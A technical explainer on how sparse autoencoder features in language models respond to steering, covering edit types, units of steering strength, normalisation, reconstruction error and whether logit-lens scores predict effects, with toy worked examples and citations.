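# Measuring how sparse autoencoder features respond to steering, and how the measurements mislead

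## Features, steering and what sensitivity means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and many features match something a person can name, such as a particular bridge or an error in code. To steer the model, a researcher adds a feature's direction to the model's activations during a run and watches how the output changes. Steering sensitivity is how much the output changes for a given amount of steering. Researchers measure it to pick features for controlling a model and to check whether a feature's label fits its effect on the output.

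### How an SAE splits an activation

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, through its layers. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Anything a researcher adds to the residual stream partway through the model is therefore an input to every later layer and also has a direct path to the output.

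Write $h$ for the residual stream at one token and one layer. An SAE for that layer computes

$$a_i(h)=\sigma(w_i\cdot h+b_i),\qquad \hat h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i a_i(h)\,d_i,\qquad e=h-\hat h.$$

The encoder produces the feature activations $a_i$, non-negative numbers that are mostly zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by its feature's decoder direction $d_i$ and sums the results to give the reconstruction $\hat h$. The vector $e$ is the reconstruction error, and $b_i$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets. The activation function $\sigma$ varies between designs. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. JumpReLU replaces everything below a threshold with zero, and the threshold is learned for each feature. TopK keeps only the $k$ highest scores at each token.

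Training balances a small squared error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ against few or weak activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The average number of features active at a token, called the SAE's L0, was below 300. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% could remain in $e$, which any edit that replaces $h$ with $\hat h$ discards.

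Each feature has two directions, $w_i$ to detect it and $d_i$ to write it. The dictionary holds far more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so the decoder directions overlap, and a good detector has to ignore the overlap. In an invented two-dimensional example, let $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(0.6,0.8)$. If the activation contains only feature 2, at strength 5, then $h=(3,4)$. The dot product of $h$ with $d_1$ is 3, so a detector that used $d_1$ would wrongly report feature 1. The direction $w_1=(1,-0.75)$ gives 1 on $d_1$ and 0 on $d_2$, so it reads feature 1 correctly however much of feature 2 is present. But $w_1$ would be a poor steering direction, because adding it also pushes $h$ down along the second axis, where feature 1 has no component. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make the general point in *Steering LLMs?* that the encoder's weights need not be a clean picture of the feature,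 because the encoder discriminates, whereas the decoder generates, so its directions are the more natural representation.

### Adding a direction, and reading off the result

The simplest form of steering replaces $h$ with $h+\alpha d_i$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages. They then clamped the feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value. When they set that value to ten times the feature's normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

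A cheap way to guess at such effects without running the model is the logit lens. It projects a vector straight onto the vocabulary, as if no later layer intervened. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write it for a decoder direction as

$$\ell(d_i)=W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i),$$

where $W_U$ holds one output vector per token and LN is the model's final normalisation, which rescales a vector before the projection. Leave out LN, take the direction $(0.6,0.8)$ from above, and suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens. The lens score of a token is then the dot product of its output vector with the direction.

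| Token | Output vector | Logit lens score | Probability before | Probability after adding the direction once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hair | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| school | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| the | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The probabilities in the last column hold only if the edit happens right before the output. When a real model is steered at an earlier layer, the later layers can change the edit's effect. Arad and colleagues describe a layer 8 feature in a Gemma 2 model (one of Google's open models). Its top lens tokens are all spellings of "primary", but under strong steering the model mostly repeated "school", as though continuing a text that ended in "primary". They call this an input feature, one that mainly tracks what the model has read. For a layer 22 feature whose lens tokens are forms of "hair", moderate steering made the model complete the opening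 "She saw" as a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is $\sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$. With the steered probabilities from the table as $P$ and the original ones as $Q$, the sum is $0.38\ln 3.8+0.08\ln 0.42+0.54\ln 0.77$, or about 0.29. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.23, so a paper has to state which order it used. KL divergence is never negative, and any change in the distribution makes it positive, so it doesn't show whether the change favoured "hair".

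### A definition with five choices in it

Let $m$ be a readout, meaning any number that one can compute from a run of the model, and let $\Delta$ be the edit to the residual stream. The steering effect in one context is the readout with the edit minus the readout without it. Steering sensitivity is the average of this difference over contexts $c$, divided by the size of the edit:

$$S=\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\big[m(h_c+\Delta)-m(h_c)\big]}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

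In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) call the numerator the finite effect of an intervention. For steering, they also push in both directions and compute $\big[m(h+\varepsilon d_i)-m(h-\varepsilon d_i)\big]/2\varepsilon$, which cancels any part of the response that is the same in both directions.

A value of $S$ means little unless we specify the edit, its strength, the contexts, the readout, and the reference for comparison.

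"Steering feature 8827" can refer to different edits. Guo and colleagues add the feature's decoder direction only at the final token of the prompt, while Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the feature at every token. The size of the change made by a clamp varies from token to token, depending on how active the feature already was, so there is no single $\|\Delta\|$ to divide by.

Measured sensitivity depends on steering strength because responses are rarely linear. In the three-token example, the probability of "hair" rises from 0.10 at strength 0 to 0.38, 0.76 and 0.99 at strengths 1, 2 and 4. The average gain per unit of strength, measured from 0, is therefore 0.28, 0.33 or 0.22 depending on the strength chosen, even though the direction and context are the same. Using the logit of "hair" minus the logit of "the" as the readout removes the problem, at least in this toy example, because that difference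 rises by exactly 1.6 per unit at every strength.

One remedy is to fit a line through measurements at several steering strengths. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) does this for steering vectors that do not come from an SAE. It plots the mean difference in logits between two answers against seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5, and defines steerability as the slope of the fitted line. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) objects that this slope does not separate how large an effect is attainable from how much steering strength is needed to reach it. The objection is sound, because two features can have the same slope at small strengths and very different maximum effects. For example, if two features each raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points per unit of strength, but one levels off at 20 points and the other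 climbs to 80, a line fitted to small strengths gives them the same score, even though only the second is of much use for making the model refuse.

The definition can also run backwards. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, fix the effect and look for the smallest strength that achieves it,

$$\alpha^*(f)=\min\{\alpha: B(\alpha,f)-B(0)\ge T\},$$

with $B$ the share of prompts that the model refuses and $T$ a rise of 10 percentage points. A low $\alpha^*$ means a sensitive feature. The measure has the merit of answering a practical need, the choice of a coefficient, but it can take only the values on the grid of strengths that somebody tried. Where none of them reaches the threshold, all one learns is that $\alpha^*$ lies above the largest. In one of their settings, a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, this happened for 12 of 100 features.

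Sensitivity is an average over contexts, so opposite effects can cancel. A direction that raises a readout by 0.3 in half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest has a sensitivity of zero, even though it affects every prompt. For this reason, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports both the mean effect and the fraction of samples for which steering moved the readout the wrong way. The readout's starting value also limits the effect, since if "hair" already has a probability of 0.95, steering can raise it by at most 0.05. Many experiments steer a feature in contexts where it would not have fired. For example, Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for addition while Claude 3 Sonnet evaluated code that multiplies 1 by 2, and the answer changed from 2 to 3.

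If the reference is the same model without the edit, the comparison can include changes that have nothing to do with the feature. In the formula that Arad and colleagues give, the SAE's edited reconstruction replaces $h$ with no error term, so this comparison counts the reconstruction error as part of the steering effect. Jørgensen and Hansen add $e$ back after the edit, which removes that error from the comparison. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) instead uses as its baseline a run through the same sparse pathway at strength zero, with the same prompts and random numbers, and reports the shift from the original model to that baseline separately. It also compares steering methods at equal KL divergence of the output, since equal nominal strengths can change the output by different amounts.

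### Three quantities called sensitivity

In work on SAEs, "sensitivity" can mean how much the model's output changes when someone steers a feature, how much a feature's activation changes when someone steers something else, or how reliably a feature fires on texts that resemble the ones that activate it. A feature that scores high on one of these measures need not score high on the others.

The formula above covers the first two, but $m$ is different in each. If $m$ is a token's probability or a refusal rate, $S$ describes how strongly the steered feature affects the output. If $m$ is the activation of another feature, $S$ describes how much that feature responds. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) adds up responses of this second kind for a given steered feature, and uses the term collateral spread for the breadth and size of the change in all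 the other features.

Measuring how reliably a feature fires differs from steering because it doesn't involve editing the model. Templeton and colleagues called this reliability feature sensitivity and found it hard to measure, since it requires an unbiased supply of texts about a concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses a language model to generate the texts. For each feature, the paper gives GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate it, with no description of the feature, and has it write ten new passages of the same kind. The score is the share of new passages on which the feature fires. A low score could reflect bad imitations, so human annotators compared passages that had failed to activate a feature with real activating ones. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the real ones, against 83% for further real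 examples, so most misses reflect the feature rather than bad imitations. Even among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer.

On SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average feature sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at a width of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at a million. It fell in all seven SAE designs tested. The size of the drop is less certain, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare or that stopped firing once the passage was cut short, which removed 51% of the features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) question whether width is the cause. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, varied width and $k$ independently, and tested features on paraphrases. For rare features, sensitivity dropped from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$ rose from 32 to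 128, while width made a difference of about two percentage points. Tian and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with higher sensitivity when more features were active, but their average was not limited to rare features. Width may still matter somewhat. When Huang and colleagues held $k$ at 64 on Gemma 2 9B, making the dictionary four times as wide lowered the score for rare features from 0.672 to 0.647.

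The following sections cover the steered model's output and the response of other features. Feature sensitivity, as Tian and colleagues define it, is a property of the encoder. Additive steering does not use the encoder, because it adds $d_i$ to the residual stream whether or not the feature would have fired there. Reliable detection therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature steers strongly, and a feature that misses half of the texts it should catch may still do so.

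*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) gives a rough measure of how weakly detection and steering can be related. The study edited the images that a driving model receives, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and recorded how much each SAE feature's activation changed. It then amplified the same features directly and recorded the change in braking. The two changes had the same sign in 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%, and their correlation was 0.172. That correlation accounts for about 3% of the variance, even among features chosen for their strong response to the edited images, though it is positive and the paper presents it as evidence of alignment.

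## The intervention and its unit of strength

Most ways of steering a feature move the residual stream $h$ along the feature's decoder direction $d_i$, giving $h'=h+\delta\,d_i$. They differ in the coefficient $\delta$, which may depend on the feature's activation $a_i$ before the edit. The table shows $\delta$ at three tokens, where $a_i$ is 0, 3 and 8.

| Edit | $\delta$ | $a_i=0$ | $a_i=3$ | $a_i=8$ |
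|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive steering with strength 5 | $\alpha$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Clamping to a target of 5 | $t-a_i$ | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Scaling the activation by 2 | $(k-1)\,a_i$ | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Zero-ablation | $-a_i$ | 0 | −3 | −8 |
| Mean-ablation with a mean of 1 | $\bar a_i-a_i$ | 1 | −2 | −7 |

### Types of edit

Additive steering with a negative strength subtracts the feature's direction from the residual stream even when the feature is absent. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, raises the concern that additive edits may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model.

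To clamp a feature, Jørgensen and Hansen encode $h$, replace $a_i$ with a target $t$, decode, and add the reconstruction error $e$ back. The contributions of all the other features stay as they were, so

$$\hat h+(t-a_i)\,d_i+e=h+(t-a_i)\,d_i.$$

A clamp therefore adds the decoder direction multiplied by the target minus the current activation. In the table, the same setting amplifies the feature at the first two tokens and suppresses it at the third. Suppose each unit of $\delta$ raises some logit by 0.1. The clamp then raises the logit by 0.5 at the first token and lowers it by 0.3 at the third. A researcher who averages these two changes would underestimate the feature's effect, even though the effect per unit of $\delta$ is the same at both tokens. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* uses additive steering to avoid these sign flips.

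The flips disappear once the target exceeds the feature's highest natural activation. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, so $\delta$ was between nine and ten times the maximum at any ordinary token, which is nearly the same as adding a constant.

Clamping a feature sets the activation that the decoder uses, but the encoder may compute a different activation from the edited vector. Adding $\delta d_i$ changes the encoder's score by $\delta\,(w_i\cdot d_i)$. If $w_i\cdot d_i=0.7$, clamping a feature from 2 to 12 raises its score by 7, so re-encoding the edited vector gives an activation of 9.

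Scaling a feature's activation has no effect in contexts where the feature is off, while additive steering acts in every context. This difference matters for averages because SAE features rarely fire. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction*, which sampled 300 features from each of four models, the average feature fired in only 1 to 2% of contexts. If doubling such a feature's activation moves a readout by 0.5 wherever the feature fires, the average change over random contexts is at most 0.01.

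Zero-ablation clamps a feature to 0, and mean-ablation clamps it to its average activation over some reference text. The choice of text can matter more than the choice between the two methods. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens, with an average activation of 6 on those tokens, its mean over all tokens is 0.06, and mean-ablation hardly differs from zero-ablation. The mean over texts about the feature's concept might be 4, and clamping to that value would leave most of the feature's activation in place. Both kinds of ablation measure how much the model relies on a feature where it already fires, so a large ablation effect does not imply a large effect from adding the feature elsewhere.

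Anthropic lists three alternatives it had not tried: scaling, projective steering and conditional steering, which changes one feature only where another is active. Projective steering removes the component of $h$ along $d_i$. The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows how this differs from ablation. In that example, $h=(3,4)$ contains only feature 2, and $d_1=(1,0)$. Zero-ablating feature 1 does nothing because its activation is already 0, but projecting out $d_1$ leaves $(0,4)$, which removes part of feature 2's contribution because its direction overlaps with $d_1$.

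### Why "per unit of activation" is ambiguous

The scale of a feature's activation is a matter of bookkeeping. Multiply the activation by a positive number $c$ and divide the decoder vector by $c$, and the contribution to the reconstruction is unchanged:

$$(c\,a_i)\,\frac{d_i}{c}=a_i\,d_i.$$

But the effect per unit of activation changes by a factor of $1/c$, because one unit now corresponds to a vector $1/c$ times as long.

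Suppose a feature's decoder vector has norm 0.5 and its activation at some token is 8, so it contributes a vector of length 4. An equivalent SAE could give the same feature a decoder norm of 2 and an activation of 2, which is a rescaling with $c=1/4$. If a logit rises by 0.3 for each unit of length along this direction, it rises by 0.15 per unit of activation in the first SAE and by 0.6 in the second. The feature looks four times as sensitive in the second SAE, although the model and the direction are the same. Steering with $\alpha=10$ adds a vector of length 5 with the first SAE and 20 with the second.

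Templeton and colleagues removed the ambiguity by multiplying each encoder output by the norm of its decoder vector and calling the product the feature activation. Each direction then has length 1, and the activation is the length of the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The training penalty that keeps activations small uses the same product. Without the decoder norm, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking an encoder output and lengthening its decoder vector, without changing the reconstruction.

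Decoder vectors vary in length in some published SAEs. *Pre-Intervention Prediction* found no variation in decoder norm among its sampled features for GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. In Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of the norm was 26% of the mean. The study added each decoder vector once, with $\alpha=1$, and measured the length of the resulting change in the logits. Across the Llama features, the rank correlation between decoder norm and the size of this change was 0.73, and it was 0.64 in an SAE four times as wide. Ranking these features by their effect at $\alpha=1$ therefore largely ranks them by the length of the vector added. Dividing each effect by $\|d_i\|$ would correct for this if the response is roughly linear at that strength.

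### Units of strength

Stating the length of the added vector, $\alpha\|d_i\|$, solves the rescaling problem, but it does not make strengths comparable between models or layers. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, steered Gemma 2 2B at layer 12 with vectors of a chosen length. Their method worked best at a length of 100 for making the model write about London, while at 160 the outputs narrowed to fashion shows and art exhibitions. *Pre-Intervention Prediction* steered the same model at the same layer with $\alpha=1$. If the decoder vectors there have length 1, as is common, the two studies differ by a factor of 100 in strength. The smaller edit tests how the model responds to a slight change, and the larger one tests whether steering can dominate the output, so a feature's rank in one study may not hold in the other.

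Other units tie the length of the added vector to something in the model or the text. In an invented example, features A and B have decoder vectors of length 1, and their highest activations are 40 and 10. In the first prompt, the residual stream has norm 200 and the strongest feature has an activation of 80. In the second, these values are 160 and 40. The table gives the length of the vector that each rule adds.

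| Rule for the strength | A, first prompt | B, first prompt | A, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed length of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half of the residual norm | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 2.5 times the feature's own maximum | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 1.25 times the strongest activation in the prompt | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| The length that raises the loss by 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

All five rules agree on feature A in the first prompt, yet they disagree by up to a factor of four on feature B.

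Strength measured as a multiple of the feature's own maximum activation doesn't change when the feature is rescaled, because the maximum and the decoder vector scale inversely. It also shows how far the edit exceeds the feature's natural activation. But the maximum depends on how much text the researcher searched, and a single unusual passage can raise it. A feature with a low maximum also receives a small edit, so its effect may look weak in this unit but strong per unit length of the added vector.

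Arad and colleagues add $s\cdot a_{\max}$ to the feature's activation, where $a_{\max}$ is the highest activation of any feature in the prompt. They tried values of $s$ from 0.2 to 20 and used 10 to score a feature's effect on the next token. For a given $s$, all features tested on the same prompt get the same increase in activation, but the increase varies between prompts with the activation of a feature that may be unrelated to the one being tested. Chalnev and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B with very large activations on the marker that opens every text. If the search for $a_{\max}$ includes that marker, such a feature could determine the strength in every prompt.

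Anthropic varied its "steering factor" from −20 to 20, a range it calls arbitrary. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. This common range is convenient for choosing a strength, but the features may still differ in how much they affect the behaviours they are supposed to control. Converting a steering factor to a vector length also requires knowing the scale of each feature.

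Some researchers choose the strength by testing several and comparing the results. Jørgensen and Hansen tried clamping targets from 100 to 575 in steps of 25 and picked the one that produced the best-rated steered text for each feature. They contrast this with AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, whose SAE baseline used one value for all features. Tuning for each feature is a fairer way to measure how well a feature can steer, but it hides differences in sensitivity, because a feature that needs a target of 500 can score as well as one that needs 100.

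Chalnev and colleagues instead match strengths by how much steering damages the model's predictions. For each steering vector, they look for the length at which the model's cross-entropy loss is 0.5 above its unsteered value. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, an increase of 0.5 means the geometric mean of this probability over tokens falls to $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, of its unsteered value.

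The matched length itself measures how sensitive the loss is to a direction. A direction that reaches the threshold at length 20 disturbs the model more per unit of length than one that needs 80. Effects recorded at matched loss instead measure how much of a desired change one gets for a fixed amount of damage. If both directions raise the activation of some target feature by 0.05 per unit of length, the recorded effects are 1 and 4, and the direction that does less damage per unit looks four times as effective.

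Chalnev and colleagues rescale all vectors to length 1 before they fit a linear model that predicts effects on features, so a direction with strong side effects enters the data with a small effect on its target. This helps them design vectors with fewer side effects. But their recorded effects are not effects per unit of length, because the vectors had different lengths before the rescaling.

### How normalisation weakens everything else

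The share of the residual norm, $\|\Delta\|/\|h\|$, matters because of how transformers read the residual stream. Before a layer uses the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales a copy of it to a standard length. Let $R$ be the norm of $h$, and add a vector of length $a$ that is orthogonal to $h$. The new norm is $\sqrt{R^2+a^2}$, so after normalisation every component of the original $h$ is smaller by the factor

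$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{R^2+a^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(a/R)^2}}.$$

The factor is about 0.97 at $a/R=1/4$, 0.89 at $1/2$, 0.71 at 1 and 0.45 at 2. A weak edit therefore leaves the rest of the residual stream almost intact. An edit as long as the residual stream ($a/R=1$) shrinks everything else the next layer reads by 29%.

The output can change for this reason alone. Suppose the edit happens right before the output, only two tokens matter, and their logits differ by 4. The less likely token has a probability of 1.8%. Now add a vector that is orthogonal to $h$ and to both tokens' output vectors, so that it adds nothing to either logit before rescaling. At $a/R=1$, the gap between the logits shrinks to 2.83 and the probability triples to 5.6%. At $a/R=1/4$, it rises only to 2.0%. This change would be included in the feature's measured KL divergence, which is one reason to compare features with random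 directions of the same length.

Normalisation also limits the effect of increasing the strength. After normalisation, the added vector makes up $(a/R)/\sqrt{1+(a/R)^2}$ of the total length, which is 0.24 at $a/R=1/4$, 0.71 at 1 and 0.89 at 2. Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 therefore raises the share by only a quarter, and the effect per unit of strength tends to fall even if the later layers respond linearly to their input.

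When the added vector is not orthogonal to $h$, the new norm is $\sqrt{R^2+2aR\cos\theta+a^2}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the added vector and $h$. A vector that points partly against $h$ can shorten the residual stream. With $\cos\theta=-0.5$ and $a/R=1/2$, the norm falls to $0.87R$, and components orthogonal to the added vector grow by 15% relative to the norm instead of shrinking. So two features steered at the same $a/R$ can weaken or strengthen the other components by different amounts.

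### When reconstruction error counts as steering

If an implementation drops the error $e$, as the formula of Arad and colleagues does, the edited vector is

$$\hat h+\delta\,d_i=h+\delta\,d_i-e.$$

Removing $e$ can change the activation more than adding $\delta d_i$ does. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues leave at most 35% of the variance unexplained. At that limit, the typical length of $e$ is about 59% ($\sqrt{0.35}$) of the activation's typical distance from its mean.

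A run at strength zero exposes the problem. Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests, 16% when the unedited reconstruction replaces its activations, and 20% when the feature is also steered. The steered model's refusal rate is 10 percentage points above the original's, but 6 of those points come from the reconstruction alone. Dividing by the strength makes this error larger for weak edits, because the 6 points remain however small the strength becomes. Reconstruction error probably matters less for ranking features on the same prompt, since they all share the same $e$, than for judging the size of any one effect.

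If the unsteered run also passes through the SAE, the two runs differ by exactly $\delta d_i$ at the edited layer, but both then lack $e$, so the model being measured may respond differently from the original. Adding $e$ back keeps the original model as the baseline and is usually the better choice for steering. With ablation, however, adding $e$ back can lead to an underestimate of how much the model uses a concept, because any part of the concept that the SAE fails to capture may remain in $e$.

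### Which tokens, and when

*Pre-Intervention Prediction* edits only the last token of each 48-token context. Chalnev and colleagues add their vector at every token while the model reads a short prompt and writes a 32-token continuation, so the model receives more than thirty edits, each with a vector of the stated length. Information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an edit at the last token leaves the processing of the preceding text unchanged. Editing every token also changes the information that the last token receives from earlier ones. Two studies can therefore report the same strength but change the model's processing by very different amounts.

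Jørgensen and Hansen also edit the beginning-of-text token. Every later token can attend to it, so editing it can influence the whole text. Its residual stream vector often has a much larger norm than those of ordinary tokens, in which case the same steering vector is a smaller fraction of that norm.

For a chat model, it also matters whether the edit covers the user's message. Anthropic steered both the user's question and the answer, and lists this as a limitation because a different answer may come from a different reading of the question. Steering only the response tokens would avoid this. Steering only the prompt still affects the response, because the response tokens attend to the edited prompt tokens.

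When steering continues during generation, the text the model has already written also affects what it writes next. Once a steered model has written "hair", the word is part of its context and makes further mentions likely even without the edit. A count of words in a long continuation includes this feedback, unlike a probability measured at the first new token.

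## What a feature's weights predict about steering

Researchers can examine an SAE's weights without running the model on a prompt, so if the weights predicted how strongly each feature steers, they could rank every feature in the dictionary with very little compute. The weights determine the vector that steering adds, but the response to that vector also depends on the rest of the model and on the prompt.

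### What the weights describe

Four quantities need no run of the model:

| Quantity | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | $\lVert d_i\rVert$ | The length of the vector that one unit of activation adds |
| Logit lens scores | $W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$ | The tokens the direction would promote if no later layer intervened |
| Decoder cosine | $\dfrac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$ | How closely two features' decoder directions align |
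| Encoder–decoder dot product | $w_j\cdot d_i$ | How much one unit of feature $i$ raises the encoder's score for feature $j$ |

The decoder cosine between two features is the same in either order, but the encoder–decoder dot product depends on the order, and the two measures can give different answers about whether the features interact. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the decoder directions $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(0.6,0.8)$ have a cosine of 0.6, but the dot product of the encoder direction $w_1=(1,-0.75)$ with $d_2$ is exactly 0.

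Trained SAEs show a similar pattern. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open model. When two features were often and strongly active together, their decoder directions tended to point partly the same way, but their encoder–decoder dot products stayed close to zero. When the encoder had to reuse the decoder's weights, with unit norms and no bias, the directions of such pairs were close to orthogonal. The cosine between two decoder directions therefore depends partly on the SAE's design.

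A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can also point in different directions. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that the cosine between the two averaged about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma 2 9B and about 0.55 in its early layers. The values for Llama 3.1 8B were well below Gemma's. They also projected the encoder vectors onto the model's input embeddings to see which tokens each feature responds to. In Llama's early layers, many features had coherent input tokens, but almost none had coherent output tokens. By the last layer, more than half had coherent output tokens. An early feature with meaningless output tokens may therefore still have a clear role in processing the input.

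### The direction and the gradient

Suppose the readout $m$ is smooth and the edit is small. A first-order expansion gives

$$m(h+\alpha d_i)-m(h)\approx \alpha\, g(h)\cdot d_i,\qquad g(h)=\nabla_h m(h).$$

The gradient $g$ lists how fast the readout rises as each coordinate of the residual stream rises. Averaging over contexts and dividing by the length of the edit gives the steering sensitivity for small strengths,

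$$S\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}_c[g(h_c)]\cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}.$$

This is the component of the model's average gradient along the SAE's decoder direction $d_i$. Unlike $d_i$, the gradient changes with the prompt and the choice of readout.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which predates SAEs for language models, defined a classifier's "conceptual sensitivity" as the derivative of a class score along a direction that represents a concept. A LessWrong post, *finding features causally upstream of refusal*, applies the same formula to SAE features. It takes the dot product of each decoder vector with the gradient of a refusal readout, sums over the prompt's tokens, and uses the result to shortlist features for steering. This score requires a backward pass through the model, so it can't be computed from the weights alone.

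The table shows why the gradient matters. It gives the effect per unit of steering strength for the two decoder directions above, which both have length 1, in two contexts with different gradients.

| Feature | Context with gradient (0, 5) | Context with gradient (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, direction (1, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| 2, direction (0.6, 0.8) | 4 | 3 |

Feature 2 steers more strongly in contexts where the gradient is (0, 5), and feature 1 steers more strongly where it is (5, 0). No score computed from the decoder directions alone can give both rankings. Feature 1 has the stronger average effect only if more than two thirds of the contexts have the gradient (5, 0).

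The cosine between two features' decoder directions limits how much their steering effects can differ. For two unit-length directions with cosine $c$, the effects of a small edit, per unit of strength, differ by at most $\lVert g\rVert\sqrt{2-2c}$, where $g$ is the gradient. At $c=0.95$ the limit is 0.32 times the length of the gradient, so near-duplicates must have similar small-edit effects in every context. Most features have no such close neighbour. Among 100 features that Khan and colleagues studied in Gemma 2 2B, the cosine with the nearest other decoder direction averaged 0.39. At that cosine the limit is 1.10 times the length of the gradient, which is more than the largest effect a unit-length direction can have. Knowing how strongly a feature's nearest neighbour steers is therefore usually little help in predicting how strongly the feature itself does.

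### When logit lens scores predict the effect

If we ignore the final normalisation, the gradient of a token's logit right before the output is that token's output vector. The dot product of this vector with $d_i$ is the logit lens score. The logit lens is therefore the gradient formula with the token's output vector as the gradient for every prompt.

At earlier layers, the remaining layers also respond to the edit. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final residual stream of a steered model as

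$$h+\alpha d_i+R(\alpha),$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything that the later layers add. The lens keeps the term $\alpha d_i$ and leaves out the change in $R$. In the three-token example from the first section, "hair" has the output vector (2, 1), so feature 2 has a lens score of 2.0 for it. Suppose that in some context the later layers respond to each unit of the edit by adding $(-0.9,-0.4)$. That response lowers the logit of "hair" by 2.2, and the total effect is $-0.2$ per unit. Steering then makes "hair" slightly less likely, even though it is the feature's top lens token.

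In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested how well lens scores predict the effects of steering, using vectors that do not come from an SAE. Each vector was the mean activation on prompts with a chosen answer minus the mean activation on prompts with other answers. Across three models, the vector's lens score for the chosen answer had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the change in that answer's probability. For factual concepts in Gemma 2 2B, steering at the middle layer had no effect, while steering near the end of the model worked.

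Part of this success comes from depth. Billa also measured how often the lens recovers the correct answer from the activations at each layer. This accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the steering effect when all layers and tasks were pooled, but both rise towards the output. Holding depth constant reduced the correlation to 0.51. The tasks also suit the lens, because every correct answer is a single token. A feature that makes the model more polite has no such token, so its lens scores may be poor predictors of its effect.

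Liu and Deng took 100 SAE features with coherent lens tokens from each of 16 layers across Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ablated each feature at the token where it fired most strongly. The median change in the logit of the feature's top lens token ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. The median change was only about 0.02 to 0.13 for control features, which had no coherent lens tokens but had about the same decoder norm and fired at the same place.

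This is good evidence that lens tokens often identify a real effect, but the comparison with the controls exaggerates the contrast. Liu and Deng scored both ablations on the tested feature's readout, so a control feature that strongly promoted some other token would have scored low. The full KL divergence avoids this problem, and it was also much larger for the features with coherent tokens, at 0.02 to 0.38 against 0.005 or less. However, ablation removes $a_i d_i$, and they matched only the norm of $d_i$. They chose each prompt because it strongly activated the tested feature. If that feature had an activation of 40 and its control had an activation of 4, ablating the tested feature removed a vector ten times as long.

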